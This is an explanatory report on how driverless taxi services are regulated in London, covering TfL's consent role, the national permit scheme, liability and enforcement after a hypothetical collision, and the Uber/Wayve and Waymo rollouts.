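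Sadiq Khan, the Mayor, said in December 2025 that TfL's consent would depend on whether an application supported the objectives of his transport strategy. The strategy favours walking, cycling and public transport, which raises the question of whether any car service could qualify. OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* cites Glenn Lyons, a professor of future mobility at the University of the West of England, who considers this an open question. Lyons thought that safety improvements might depend on restricting pedestrians, for example with American-style jaywalking rules, which would conflict with a strategy meant to encourage walking.

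Richardson (2026), writing for the business group BusinessLDN in *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*, argued that driverless services could fit the strategy if they took night workers home, served the parts of outer London with fewer buses and trains, and brought people to stations. That seems right for some services. But a company free to choose would probably prefer the centre, where there are more customers, and Richardson also warned that the market might concentrate services in busier or wealthier areas.

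TfL could read the strategy so strictly that no car service would ever pass. The consent requirement would then amount to a ban, and a company might ask a court to decide whether TfL had really considered its application.

At a conference in Manchester in April 2026, Lord said that TfL would permit driverless cars only if they did not increase congestion, according to Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital's traffic*. TfL would probably struggle to apply this test to a pilot. London has some 130,000 registered minicabs, so a fleet of 50 driverless cars would add only one for every 2,600, too few to have a measurable effect on traffic. If TfL refused such a pilot because of congestion, it would in effect be objecting to the thousands of cars that might follow.

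### Confusion about which rules apply

In March, Lord gave the Assembly's transport committee a different account of TfL's power. Caroline Russell, the Green politician who chairs the committee, asked whether TfL could block a driverless service. Lord replied that the cars would have to meet TfL's private hire requirements, and that "no driverless vehicle would comply as it stands".

This misdescribed the permit scheme, because a service with a permit does not need a private hire licence. OnLondon pointed out at the time that the Act could disapply the rules Lord was relying on. The permit regulations had not yet come into force, which may explain his answer. *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) still reported the same warning from TfL at the end of April.

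By July, TfL was describing the system correctly. A spokesperson told the Local Democracy Reporting Service that automated services would need a government permit, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. TfL can still use its private hire standards as a guide when deciding on consent, since DfT's list of considerations includes taxi and private hire policy, but it can't treat those standards as legal requirements.

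### The guidance TfL has not published

TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide whether to consent. In July, sources at TfL said it would do so shortly. When the London Assembly published the transport committee's report in October, TfL had still not given a date. A few days later, Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported that TfL was drafting the guidance and would draw on the committee's recommendations. He thought the guidance might cover the number of cars and where they could operate. TfL does not appear to have published it by early December.

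TfL has no legal duty to produce guidance, and companies can apply without it. But because TfL cannot give a conditional answer, they need guidance more than they otherwise would. Published criteria would also help TfL, which could point to them if a company challenged a refusal. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the missing guidance was delaying launches, but *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) found that the causes were more complicated.

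None of the three groups of companies planning services in London had formally applied to DVSA by mid-October, according to Wright, so DVSA had no application on which to ask for TfL's consent. This is hard to reconcile with a July statement by the trade body techUK (2026), which expected services that year "pending" TfL's approval of applications already under consideration. techUK may have meant informal talks, or Wayve's separate request to modify private hire cars that would keep their drivers.

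In August, the transport committee gave its advice on the first real application. It said it would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage because it still had many questions about how companies would protect passengers, according to the London Assembly.

### The boroughs, and TfL's other role

The 32 London boroughs and the City of London have no power of consent. They can only give DVSA their views as traffic authorities, under section 87 of the Act.

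A borough might tell DVSA, for example, that the company's proposed pick-up point is outside a primary school. DVSA has to consider the objection and could require the cars to stop elsewhere as a condition of the permit. But if DVSA decides the pick-up point is acceptable, the borough cannot prevent the service from starting.

TfL is also a traffic authority, and DfT treats consulting traffic authorities as a separate step even when the same body has to consent. This gives TfL an indirect way to influence permit conditions. As the consenting authority it can only say yes or no, but as a traffic authority it can ask DVSA for a condition, such as keeping the cars off a particular bridge in the rush hour. It can also tell DVSA that it will refuse consent without that condition. They would need to settle this before the formal request, because DVSA will not change the service after TfL has agreed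 to it.

If a driverless minibus service would count as a local bus service, section 86 requires TfL's consent anywhere in Greater London, with the same six-week deadline.

TfL has much less influence once a service starts. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the transport committee that TfL could not put conditions on a permit because it did not issue permits. "We have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street," she said. This slightly overstates the loss of influence, because the company will need TfL's consent again if it wants more cars or a larger area, and DVSA must normally hear TfL's views before it suspends or withdraws a permit. But if the cars blocked the same bus lane every morning, TfL could only complain to DVSA and wait for it to act.

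### Deliveries do not need consent

Lord said that TfL can block a commercial taxi service, but that a company could use driverless vehicles for other purposes, such as delivering shopping or food, without TfL's approval.

The gap exists because the permit scheme covers only services that carry passengers. A driverless van carrying only groceries needs no passenger permit, so TfL has nothing to consent to. The company would still need a vehicle special order, but the government decides on those.

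Requiring consent only for passenger services makes sense if the purpose is to protect passengers, but much less sense if it is to limit congestion, because a delivery vehicle takes up as much of the road as a taxi of the same size. In principle, a company that failed to get TfL's consent could use the same cars to deliver takeaways on the same streets, provided its special order allowed it. None of the three groups has announced such a plan for London.

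### Why DfT wants a national permit

Russell wrote to the roads minister on 4 June 2026 to ask, among other things, why TfL was not the licensing authority for driverless services. Simon Connick, deputy director of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, replied for the government on 23 June.

Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, said the arrangement followed the recommendation of the Law Commissions, which had found the existing licences unsuited to driverless vehicles. He gave the example of a car club, which rents out cars by the hour. Customers normally drive themselves, so a car club is quite different from a minicab firm. If the car can drive the customer, both businesses sell the same service under different laws.

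Licensing rules would also need to change to suit self-driving vehicles, which would have consequences for safety. Connick said the need for consistency and expertise was a key reason for the Law Commissions' recommendation. He argued that under the national system, safety standards are the same throughout Great Britain, while local authorities keep "appropriate influence" over services in their areas.

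These are good reasons not to leave the job to hundreds of local licensing authorities, but they are less convincing as a case against giving it to TfL, which regulates one of the largest taxi and minicab trades in the country. Safety does not require DVSA to issue the permits either, because the VCA could continue to assess the cars if TfL handled the passenger service. DVSA's relevant experience is mostly with lorries and buses, so TfL arguably has more expertise in taxis.

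Consistency is the better argument. A company that wanted to operate in London, Leeds and Bristol would prefer to prepare one kind of application, and if London got its own system, other large cities would want one too. But under the current scheme the company already needs each city's consent, and each city can apply its own criteria, so the national permit has reduced local variation less than Connick's letter implies.

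The letter also does not clearly distinguish the role of TfL from that of the boroughs. Connick described both as traffic authorities with a formal role in considering "local impacts and suitability". A reader could conclude that Hackney had the same say as TfL, but only TfL can stop a permit.

### The Assembly's case for giving TfL control

The transport committee published a report on 12 October recommending that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits, and limit fleets, when the full regulations under the Act take effect in 2027. The committee saw the present system as an interim arrangement for small early trials, according to EconoTimes.

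The committee's main complaint is that TfL gets one chance to consent and then loses control. It wants TfL to consider a long list of matters before agreeing, including data sharing, accessibility, passenger safety and how the cars deal with emergency services. TfL can raise all of these in advance, but if a company broke its promises, DVSA would have to act. Wright, who found the committee's case persuasive, thought it unclear how far anyone could enforce what TfL had negotiated. That probably depends on whether a promise is written into the application or the permit, because a private assurance to TfL would be much harder to enforce.

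Supporters of the change also argue that TfL is better placed than a national agency to see how a new fleet would affect the rest of the transport system, since it already manages the buses, the Underground and the traffic signals. Because powers are divided, the organisation that first hears about a blocked bus route cannot act against the company responsible.

Russell told the Local Democracy Reporting Service that the government appeared to have "stepped in on London's devolved powers", and the committee's report calls for the permit power to go "back" to TfL. However, TfL never had a power to permit driverless services, and it has kept its existing powers over taxis and minicabs. If driverless cars replaced a large share of minicabs, TfL would license a shrinking trade, while DVSA would regulate the services replacing it. Passengers who booked both in the same app would probably not notice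 that different bodies regulated them.

The power to withdraw permits would make the most difference, because TfL has nothing like it now, but it would also cost money. Lord has said that TfL must be able to enforce the rules and recover its costs, and the government does not yet charge for permits. If TfL took over without the power to set fees, London's other passengers or taxpayers would in effect pay to regulate robotaxis.

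The 2027 regulations alone may not be enough to change the system, because the Act gives the permit power to the transport secretary. Ministers might be able to delegate the work to TfL, as they have to DVSA, but fully transferring the power could require Parliament to amend the Act.

### Should London be able to limit the fleets?

On 1 November the Guardian reported that Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles. According to EconoTimes' account of that story, he raised the possibility of a cap and mentioned congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and private hire drivers. He did not propose a number or a timetable. It is unclear from the account whether he wants everything the committee wants or would accept the present system with a cap added.

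A cap would give TfL a power over driverless cars that it does not have over minicabs. Lord has said London's minicab numbers are heading towards "unsustainable" levels. TaxiPoint reports that governments have preferred to leave them to the market despite repeated requests from TfL. Capping a few hundred driverless cars while leaving 130,000 minicabs uncapped would do very little to reduce traffic at first.

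A better reason for treating them differently is that a minicab firm can grow only as fast as it can attract drivers, whereas a robotaxi company with enough money can keep buying cars. TfL might reasonably want to set a limit before that happens, because it would be much harder to remove thousands of cars once people relied on them.

TfL already has some control over growth, because it can agree to 50 cars and later refuse the next 200. It could also refuse new companies once it thought there were enough cars in total. A formal cap would be more open, because everyone would know the limit in advance, and TfL would not have to justify each refusal separately. But someone would have to decide which companies get the places. If the first company to arrive took most of them, the cap would protect it from competition as well as limiting traffic.

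Some of the support for limits comes from firms with an interest in the outcome. Liam Griffin, chief executive of the minicab company Addison Lee, has called for a limited number of permits at first and a minimum fare to prevent "predatory pricing". He may be right about the risk to his drivers, but a minimum fare would also protect Addison Lee at passengers' expense.

BusinessLDN has suggested another approach to congestion, with Richardson supporting road charges that vary with demand and the scarcity of road space. London already has a congestion charge, and a more flexible version could apply to robotaxis, minicabs and driverless delivery vans. Unlike a cap on passenger services, this would address the gap that Lord identified. But voters, many of whom drive, would probably be less willing to accept it than a cap.

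### What business wants

Companies and business groups have mostly asked for quick and predictable decisions. In its June response to the committee, BusinessLDN warned that long uncertainty, fragmented decision-making or unnecessary restrictions could put off investors and lead companies to choose other cities. It wanted TfL to publish clear criteria and estimate how long its decisions would take.

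The argument for a single national route is that a company can design its service around one set of rules and one regulator, and investors can judge the risk without studying each city's politics. Waymo, Wayve and Baidu all hope to operate in many places, and a separate permit system in each would add cost without necessarily making anyone safer.

But BusinessLDN wanted the Mayor and TfL to "actively shape" the conditions for driverless services, with strong controls on empty mileage, a data-sharing system, and a forum where companies, boroughs, disability groups and emergency services could discuss problems. It did not ask the government to remove the need for TfL's consent, and its response is not really a case for control from Whitehall. TfL could do some of what BusinessLDN wanted by agreement, but it would need more power than it has now to insist on it. Fragmented decisions would also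 be less of a problem if TfL made them all in London, so the companies' interest in certainty doesn't settle which body should provide it.

Waymo has been conciliatory. In a September document about its plans for the capital, it said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". That is sensible, because complaining about TfL would be unlikely to persuade it.

### The government's position in December

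DfT's last detailed answer is still Connick's letter, in which he said the government had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review as services grew. In July a DfT spokesperson defended the system, saying that any permit for London required TfL's consent and that Parliament had fully scrutinised this requirement. The department does not appear to have published a reply to the committee's recommendations or Khan's request by early December.

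A change of government could help London's case. Andy Burnham, who was mayor of Greater Manchester before he succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, has long supported giving more power to cities, and Wright expected the committee's argument to appeal to him. Wright also reported that Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the speed of the rollout, but ministers could slow the pilots down while keeping control of the permits.

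On 3 December the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model for driverless vehicles led by public transport, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026). TfL would need less help from ministers to introduce such a model than to cap robotaxis, because it already controls London's bus network and any driverless service that resembles a bus needs its consent.

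## Who is answerable when something goes wrong?

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one passenger goes through a red light in Hackney in spring 2027 and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. The company has its special order and its permit, and the car is on the transport secretary's list. The cyclist should be able to get compensation from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. It is much harder to say whether anyone has committed a driving offence.

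### The cyclist's claim

*Part 1 Automated vehicles* (2022), the official text of the insurance provisions in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road. An injured cyclist would need to show that the car was listed as an automated vehicle, was insured, was driving itself at the time and at least partly caused the accident that injured her. She wouldn't need to find the software error or work out whether the developer, the operator or whoever cleaned the sensors was to blame.

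Section 2 of the Act requires causation but does not mention fault. However, in *The road ahead*, an article on the Act, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects liability to arise mostly from a fault with the vehicle, because the vehicle is the driver. An insurer might therefore argue that a claimant has to show the car drove badly. That argument could matter if a cyclist swerved into a taxi that was doing nothing wrong, but not if the taxi went through a red light, which is clearly bad driving.

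The insurer has to pay for death, injury and most damage to property, including the bicycle but not the taxi. The Act limits the amount for property but not for injury. If the cyclist was partly to blame, perhaps because she was riding at night without lights, she would get less. For example, if her claim was worth £40,000 and a court put a quarter of the blame on her, she would receive £30,000. To divide the blame, the court treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault.

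The insurer can't use the policy's terms to avoid paying the cyclist. If the operator had failed to install a safety-critical software update, the policy could exclude the operator's own losses, and the insurer could recover from the operator what it had paid the cyclist, as far as the policy allowed. An injured passenger would probably be in the same position as the cyclist.

The most likely dispute is over whether the car was "driving itself", meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. If a remote employee had told the car to go and it had then moved, the insurer might argue that the employee was in control. It might also argue that a car sent out in weather it was not designed for needed monitoring. If either argument succeeded, the cyclist would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the company. The Department for Transport (DfT) expects a pilot operator's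 insurance to cover ordinary third-party claims as well as claims under section 2, so she would probably still be paid, but it could take longer.

### The insurer's claim against others

Once the insurer has settled with the cyclist, section 5 lets it claim from anybody else who was liable to her. If it recovers more than it paid, it has to give her the difference.

The insurer's claim could be much harder than hers. The barristers' overview *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, from 39 Essex Chambers, points out that the 2018 Act did not change the rules on when manufacturers or others are liable for an accident. The insurer would have to show, for example, that the developer was negligent or had supplied a defective product. If the system had learned to drive from data, there might be no faulty line of code to offer as evidence.

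Giving this problem to the insurer still makes sense, because insurers have more money and expertise than an injured cyclist. The insurer can also demand access to the car's data when it sells the policy. But if one company developed the software, ran the car and bought the insurance, the insurer might have nobody else to pursue and would presumably charge that company more the following year.

### Who ran the red light?

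During the pilots, police and councils enforce traffic law in the normal way, according to *Automated passenger service permits*. This works well enough for minor matters. If a camera catches a driverless taxi in a bus lane, the council can send a penalty charge notice to the registered keeper, usually the pilot company, without knowing who was driving.

A driverless taxi running a red light is harder to deal with. In its guidance for emergency services, the Department for Transport (DfT) recommends a penalty charge notice for any moving offence caught on camera, but it defines these notices as civil penalties. Running a red light is normally a criminal matter, and the police ask the vehicle's keeper to name the driver. The keeper of a driverless taxi would have no driver to name. DfT tells officers who want to issue a ticket to follow their own force's protocol, but this doesn't help if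 the force hasn't yet written one for driverless cars.

Careless driving is harder still, because the offence requires a person who was driving. The passenger was not driving, and an employee who only gave the car advice probably wasn't either. That leaves the company, and DfT says that liability "may fall to the piloting organisation", depending on what an investigation finds. But guidance cannot create an offence, and the Law Commissions doubted that a court would treat a company overseeing a driverless car as its driver.

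The law is unsettled, and no British court has ruled on who is answerable for how a driverless taxi drives. Probably nobody could be convicted of careless driving, however badly the car drove. In its April 2026 consultation response, the Department for Transport described the 2024 Act as "setting out who is liable" and letting corporations take on that responsibility, but most of the sections that do this have not yet taken effect.

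The immunity in the 2024 Act would not help to settle who is answerable, because *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) gives it only to a user-in-charge sitting at the controls, and a driverless taxi has none. The pilots lack a penalty designed for the company.

Prosecutors would have some other options:

- They could consider offences that apply to anyone who uses a vehicle, such as using it in a dangerous condition, if they could show that faulty software made the car dangerous.
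- If the company had broken a condition of its special order, it might have lost its exemption from the rule on unattended vehicles and committed an offence by sending the car out.
- If the cyclist had died, they could consider corporate manslaughter. But the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) record that the Law Commissions found gaps in that offence and in health and safety law.
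- If somebody had interfered with the software, they could use the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle, which has covered software since 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert reported.

The law on fitting unsuitable vehicle parts changed on the same day and now covers installing software. A developer might conceivably break this law by sending out an update that made its cars ignore red lights. But prosecuting one would be risky, because Parliament presumably had garages and parts suppliers in mind when it created the original offence.

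Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves, but they would presumably still answer for their own actions, such as opening a door into a cyclist's path. A passenger who climbed into the front and grabbed the steering wheel might count as the driver.

### Reaching and securing the car

The first police officer to reach the junction might not know that the taxi was driverless. DfT does not require any outside marking, although most pilot cars will have visible sensors. The officer can look up the number plate to see whether the car is on the self-driving list. DfT also recommends that companies give emergency services a list of their plates.

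Next, the officer would make sure the car stays still, because a car programmed to pull over after a collision could badly hurt somebody trapped underneath it. The officer would call the company's emergency number and ask staff to stop the car remotely or allow manual control. DfT recommends keeping this number open whenever the cars are working or parked in public. The company's instructions should also explain how crews can disable the car on the spot, in case the phone signal is poor or staff are busy with other calls.

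A police officer or firefighter who takes manual control is liable for the car's movements until someone else takes over. To return control to the automated system, they must follow the company's procedure and try to check that the system has recognised the handover. This seems a lot to ask of a firefighter who has moved an unfamiliar car ten feet to reach a casualty. Training would help, but DfT only "anticipates" that companies will provide it, and it may consist only of a document.

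The officer also has to protect the evidence. Police have the same powers over a pilot car's data as over any other car's, and they can keep the vehicle. There may be far more data than usual, including video from several angles and a record of what the system detected. DfT says companies must give police any special cables or software needed to read the data. The company should also explain how to show that the data is authentic, because the main evidence against the company could come from the company itself.

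### What the company has to report

The company would have to notify officials of the collision within 24 hours of learning about it. The special order will require this initial notice, a fuller report within 30 days, and then periodic reports at intervals that officials set for each pilot. The passenger permit also sets a 24-hour limit for reporting what DfT calls critical incidents. If one company holds the order and its partner holds the permit, both may have to report.

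| What happened | First report under the guidance |
|---|---|
| A collision, an injury needing medical attention, a death, a vehicle fire or a safeguarding incident | Within 24 hours |
| A dangerous event that caused no harm but could have led to a collision or injury | Within 24 hours |
| A traffic offence with no other consequences | Without unreasonable delay under the permit; the special order may set its own deadline |
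| A suspected or confirmed cyber attack | Within 72 hours, with a fuller report within 30 days |

The second row should partly satisfy the lawyers who asked DfT to make companies report near misses, but it relies on the company's judgement. If the taxi had gone through the red light and missed the cyclist by a metre, the company could call it a dangerous event or an ordinary traffic offence, and would have some reason to prefer calling it an offence.

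The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. It should learn of a serious crash almost immediately, but a car might brush a cyclist's handlebars and carry on without recording a collision. Police and other enforcement agencies can report what they see through an online portal, so officials can find incidents the company has missed.

If someone had hacked the car, both sets of deadlines would apply. The company might have to report the collision on Tuesday, before it knows the cause, and the suspected attack by Thursday. DfT accepts that early cyber reports may be incomplete, provided the company makes them in good faith and later submits a full report.

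A permit holder must keep records of safety incidents for at least three years and should make the data available to victims, such as the cyclist, as far as data protection law allows. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a law firm's guide to the scheme, notes that camera footage and location data may count as personal data, so the company might need to blur other people's faces before handing over a video.

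Three years is also the usual time limit for an adult to start an injury claim in England. A child normally has until the age of 21. If the cyclist had been 12, the company could have lawfully deleted its records years before her deadline to claim, unless her family had asked for them or the permit required the company to keep them longer.

### What the agencies can do next

The police lead any investigation into offences. They can ask DfT and its agencies for technical help, or hand the investigation over by agreement. DfT can also separately investigate whether the special order and the permit should continue, without waiting for a conviction.

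The company must co-operate and should give all relevant data and documents to the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). The DVSA can also carry out random audits and inspections of a pilot, so it may already know something about how the company works.

What happens next should depend on the cause. If low sun blinded a camera at one junction, DVSA could vary the permit to keep the taxis away from that junction until the company fixed the problem. If the software misread a common type of traffic light, officials would have good reason to stop the whole fleet.

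DVSA can suspend or withdraw the permit, but that only stops the company from carrying passengers under it. The cars could still drive empty, and an empty car that ignores red lights is just as dangerous to cyclists. To take the cars off the road, the VCA would need to withdraw the special order. In a case like this the order matters more than the permit, even though most of the public argument about London has been over permits.

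Officials cannot yet fine the company, but a poor record may count against it when it next applies for a permit, which could be soon.

### What the public will find out

DfT says it will gather data partly so that the public can scrutinise its approach. It may collect information on safety, the number of cars, traffic, the work of remote staff, and how well the services suit disabled passengers. Companies will have to sign an agreement on sharing data that does not identify people. The agreement may let DfT pass the data to councils and researchers, and to the general public where there is a public interest. A company that breaks the agreement could lose its special order.

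None of this guarantees that Londoners will be able to read the report on the Hackney collision. DfT has not promised to publish individual incident reports or set dates for publishing the rest. In its March guidance, it said it was still developing a framework for reporting on the pilots. The permit holder might mention the collision in its own published report, but possibly months later and in its own words.

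The most useful figures would be collisions and traffic offences per mile driven, including miles without a passenger. Companies already have to monitor mileage with and without passengers, so DfT could publish these rates with little extra work. A bare count would mislead, because a company with three collisions in a million miles may be safer than one with a single collision in ten thousand.

### The same collision under other rules

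The cyclist would be in a different position if she had been hit by a supervised private hire car, like those in the service Uber and Wayve opened in September. Her position would change again once the rest of the 2024 Act takes effect.

| | Driverless pilot | Supervised private hire car | Full implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The car's insurer, under section 2 | Normally the motor insurer, if the driver was negligent | The car's insurer, as in a pilot |
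| Who answers for the driving | Unsettled, but perhaps the pilot company | The safety driver | The authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer or manufacturer |
| Likely penalty for the red light | Action against the special order or permit | Prosecution of the safety driver | A civil penalty for the entity |
| Deadline for reporting the collision to DfT's agencies | 24 hours | None under the pilot scheme | Future regulations will decide |

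The criminal law is much simpler when there is a safety driver. DfT expects that person to be liable as the driver, even if the software was steering. Police could consider a careless driving charge, and Transport for London could review the driver's private hire licence.

The cyclist's claim might be harder, though. Because the car needs monitoring, it does not count as driving itself, so section 2 does not apply and she would have to prove that somebody was negligent. If the car had slowed for the light, then suddenly accelerated, the safety driver might have had half a second to react, and a court could decide that no reasonable person would have stopped it. She might then have to sue the developer. She could be better off if nobody had been in the driving seat.

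Full implementation of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* should fill most of the gap in penalties. A single traffic offence by the car will be enough for the transport secretary to act against the self-driving entity. The secretary will be able to issue a compliance notice ordering the entity to fix the problem. A redress notice can require it to make up for loss, inconvenience or even "annoyance", which might mean paying people whose journeys the crash delayed. The secretary will also be able to fine the entity, and regulations can base the maximum fine on its turnover.

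The entity avoids these sanctions if the operator's failure to follow its own rules was the sole cause of the offence. If the operator sent the taxi out with a dirty camera, for example, officials could penalise the operator instead. But the entity could still be sanctioned if good software should have detected the dirt and kept the taxi from driving. If the two are separate companies, they may dispute whether the operator was solely at fault.

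These are civil sanctions, so even then nobody would necessarily be charged with careless driving. The Act's criminal offences cover other conduct, such as withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information. A bereaved family might find the lack of a careless driving charge hard to accept, but a large fine and a compulsory repair would probably do more to prevent another death than convicting one employee.

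The transport secretary must also arrange to identify and investigate incidents, and can require the police, Transport for London and the boroughs to report them. Independent inspectors will be able to investigate without assigning blame, though companies will not have to follow their recommendations. The government must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform.

The change could expose companies still running pilots to prosecution. The Act creates an offence of using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless the government has authorised its self-driving feature and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A pilot car has a special order and a place on the list, but neither counts as authorisation. Unless ministers make transitional arrangements, a company that has not moved to the new system when the offence takes effect could commit it every time it sends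 out a car. If the car killed someone, the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment.

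## What have the companies done, and why did the first service keep its drivers?

No driverless taxi appears to have carried a paying passenger in London by early December 2026. Uber and Wayve opened a small service in September, but every car has a licensed driver. Waymo had hoped to open in September but did not. Lyft and Baidu, which had also aimed for 2026, now expect to carry the public in 2027.

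### The service Uber and Wayve opened

In 2025, well before the law allowed driverless cars in Britain, Uber said it was "ready to go" with them, according to the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*. The service it eventually opened with Wayve was more cautious than that statement suggested.

In early August 2026, Transport for London (TfL) licensed some of Wayve's electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es as private hire vehicles. TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* explains that the companies call this arrangement a "triple-lock" because the same authority licenses the operator, the driver and the vehicle. The new licences were for the cars, despite the article's headline. Uber already had an operator's licence.

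TfL inspected the cars first, because Wayve had added cameras and radar to them. A TfL spokesperson said experts had found that the modifications "do not compromise passenger safety", according to Vibe 107.6's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences*. This finding was about the equipment, and TfL did not need to decide whether the software could drive safely by itself, because a person would still be responsible for driving.

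Paid rides began on 3 September. A customer who orders an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric may get a Wayve car, and can switch to an ordinary one before it arrives. Customers can't order a Wayve car specifically, but they can improve their chances of getting one by changing a setting in the app (Uber, 2026). The cars go anywhere in London except the airports, according to Tech.eu's *Londoners can now hail Wayve autonomous vehicles through Uber* (2026).

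The fare is the same as for any other Uber. A driver still sits in the front, but the app doesn't prompt passengers to tip (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026).

Kersley reported that the service launched with only 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) put the number of cars at fewer than 20. Uber says over 140,000 Londoners have signed up for a Wayve ride, or more than 11,000 for each of the 12 cars. The company plans to add cars gradually, depending on demand, "readiness" and regulation.

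### Why every car has a driver

Popa explained the day after the launch that the private hire route requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and stay legally responsible for the car, even while the software is driving. Uber and Wayve needed private hire licences to charge for rides. They relied on the government's code of practice for trials to test the software on public roads.

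This route was attractive mainly because it was fast. The companies did not need a vehicle special order, a place on the list of self-driving vehicles or an automated passenger services (APS) permit, and they started paid rides about four weeks after TfL licensed the cars. They could in theory have sought a permit for a service with safety drivers, but those drivers would still have needed taxi or private hire licences, so the companies would have gained little.

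Popa argues that the reason for the driver is "legal rather than technical". The licence does require a driver, but that doesn't explain why the companies chose it. Wayve had given a different reason in June, when its executive Kaity Fischer spoke to the BBC for *London's driverless revolution*. She said Wayve's "fully developed technology" would not need drivers, but the first service would be supervised so that the company could "ensure safety before we remove the drivers".

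Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, also said the companies had been clear from the start that they would begin with licensed drivers, according to Highways Magazine. So Uber and Wayve probably would have put drivers in their first cars even if they could have got a driverless permit that summer.

London is the first city where Wayve's technology has carried paying passengers, so the company had no commercial record from elsewhere but now has a chance to build one. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, welcomed the licences in the university's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* and said the immediate value of the supervised stage "lies in the safety evidence it can generate".

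The value of that evidence will depend on what the companies record. According to Popa, a Bloomberg journalist who took a ride in launch week said the driver's hands still hovered over the steering wheel. A driver that alert may often take over before anyone can tell whether the software would have handled the situation. To learn much about how the car would behave without a driver, Wayve would need to reconstruct, perhaps in simulation, what it was about to do each time the driver took over.

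The supervised service is unlikely to make much money, because it needs a driver as well as sensors and computers but charges no more than an ordinary minicab. It makes more sense as preparation for a driverless service than as a business.

### How the licences fit with TfL's earlier warning

In the spring, newspapers reported that TfL had said no autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards. A few months later, TfL licensed Wayve's cars. No change in the law explains this, because the permit scheme that began in May does not affect ordinary private hire licences.

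The explanation is mostly a difference in wording. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, had said only that no "driverless" vehicle could meet the private hire rules, so his warning did not cover a Mustang with a licensed driver at the wheel. TaxiPoint's headline, *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*, changed the word to "autonomous", and Stonham did the same in April. "Autonomous" can also describe a car with a safety driver, which Lord does not seem to have meant.

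By June, TfL had told the BBC that a vehicle could still be licensed for private hire if it "retains a driver who is responsible for the driving task", and that TfL would have to approve any modifications to the vehicle.

Even so, the BBC reported in the same article that it was not yet clear whether TfL would allow a supervised service under private hire law. According to PHTM, a trade magazine, the App Drivers & Couriers Union said TfL had told the union that no operator had made a formal approach. Either Wayve applied soon afterwards, or TfL did not count earlier conversations as formal.

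The union wanted TfL to halt the trial until it had explained whether safety drivers would need private hire licences and who would be liable in an accident. Under the terms of the August licences, the drivers need private hire licences and remain responsible for the car, which only partly settles who would be liable.

### The 15-car limit

TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The limit puzzled the taxi trade because TfL had said for years that it had no power to cap private hire numbers, and regulators had maintained that they must license every vehicle that meets the requirements. In *London ‘robocab’ cap sparks awkward question*, TaxiPoint asked why TfL could limit Wayve's cars but not anyone else's.

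On 28 September, TfL said it had cleared vehicle *modifications* for trials of as many as 15 cars, EconoTimes reported. The limit therefore probably applies to how many cars Wayve may modify, not to how many private hire vehicles may work for Uber. If so, Uber could add a hundred ordinary Mustangs without using any of the 15 places. It would also mean that TfL has not found a way to cap conventional minicabs, since most of them have no unusual modifications to approve.

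TfL does not appear to have explained the legal basis in more detail, and nobody has tested it in court. Wayve could argue that equipment that is safe in 15 cars is equally safe in a sixteenth. But it would be unwise to challenge TfL over this, because it will need TfL's consent for a driverless service.

If the trial year began when TfL gave its approval, it will end in August 2027. The rest of the Automated Vehicles Act may not be in force by then, so Uber and Wayve may have to ask TfL for more time unless they have a permit.

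### Waymo's missed dates

Waymo, by contrast, planned from the start to offer rides with nobody behind the wheel. Its London fleet grew from about 24 cars in January 2026 to 100 test cars by the summer, according to Jaffer's *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged*.

Mapping is one of the main differences between Waymo and Wayve. Waymo maps an area in detail before its cars drive themselves there. Wayve trains its software on driving footage and does not need to map each route, according to the BBC. This may partly explain why Wayve's cars could start almost everywhere in London while Waymo planned to begin in a small area. Having a driver in the car also makes a large area much easier to cover.

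Waymo's dates look worse if they are all treated as promises of the same thing.

| What Waymo planned | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "pilot service" | April 2026 | Autonomous test driving began, with specialists at the wheel |
| A service open to the public | As soon as September 2026 | It did not open |
| A fully driverless launch | By the fourth quarter of 2026 | No permit appears to have been granted by early December |

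On 15 September, no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Waymo did not launch there in the rest of September. It has a few weeks left to meet the fourth-quarter target, but is very unlikely to do so. If the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) had asked for TfL's consent on 5 December, TfL would have had until 15 January to reply. TfL could reply sooner, but it has shown no sign of hurrying.

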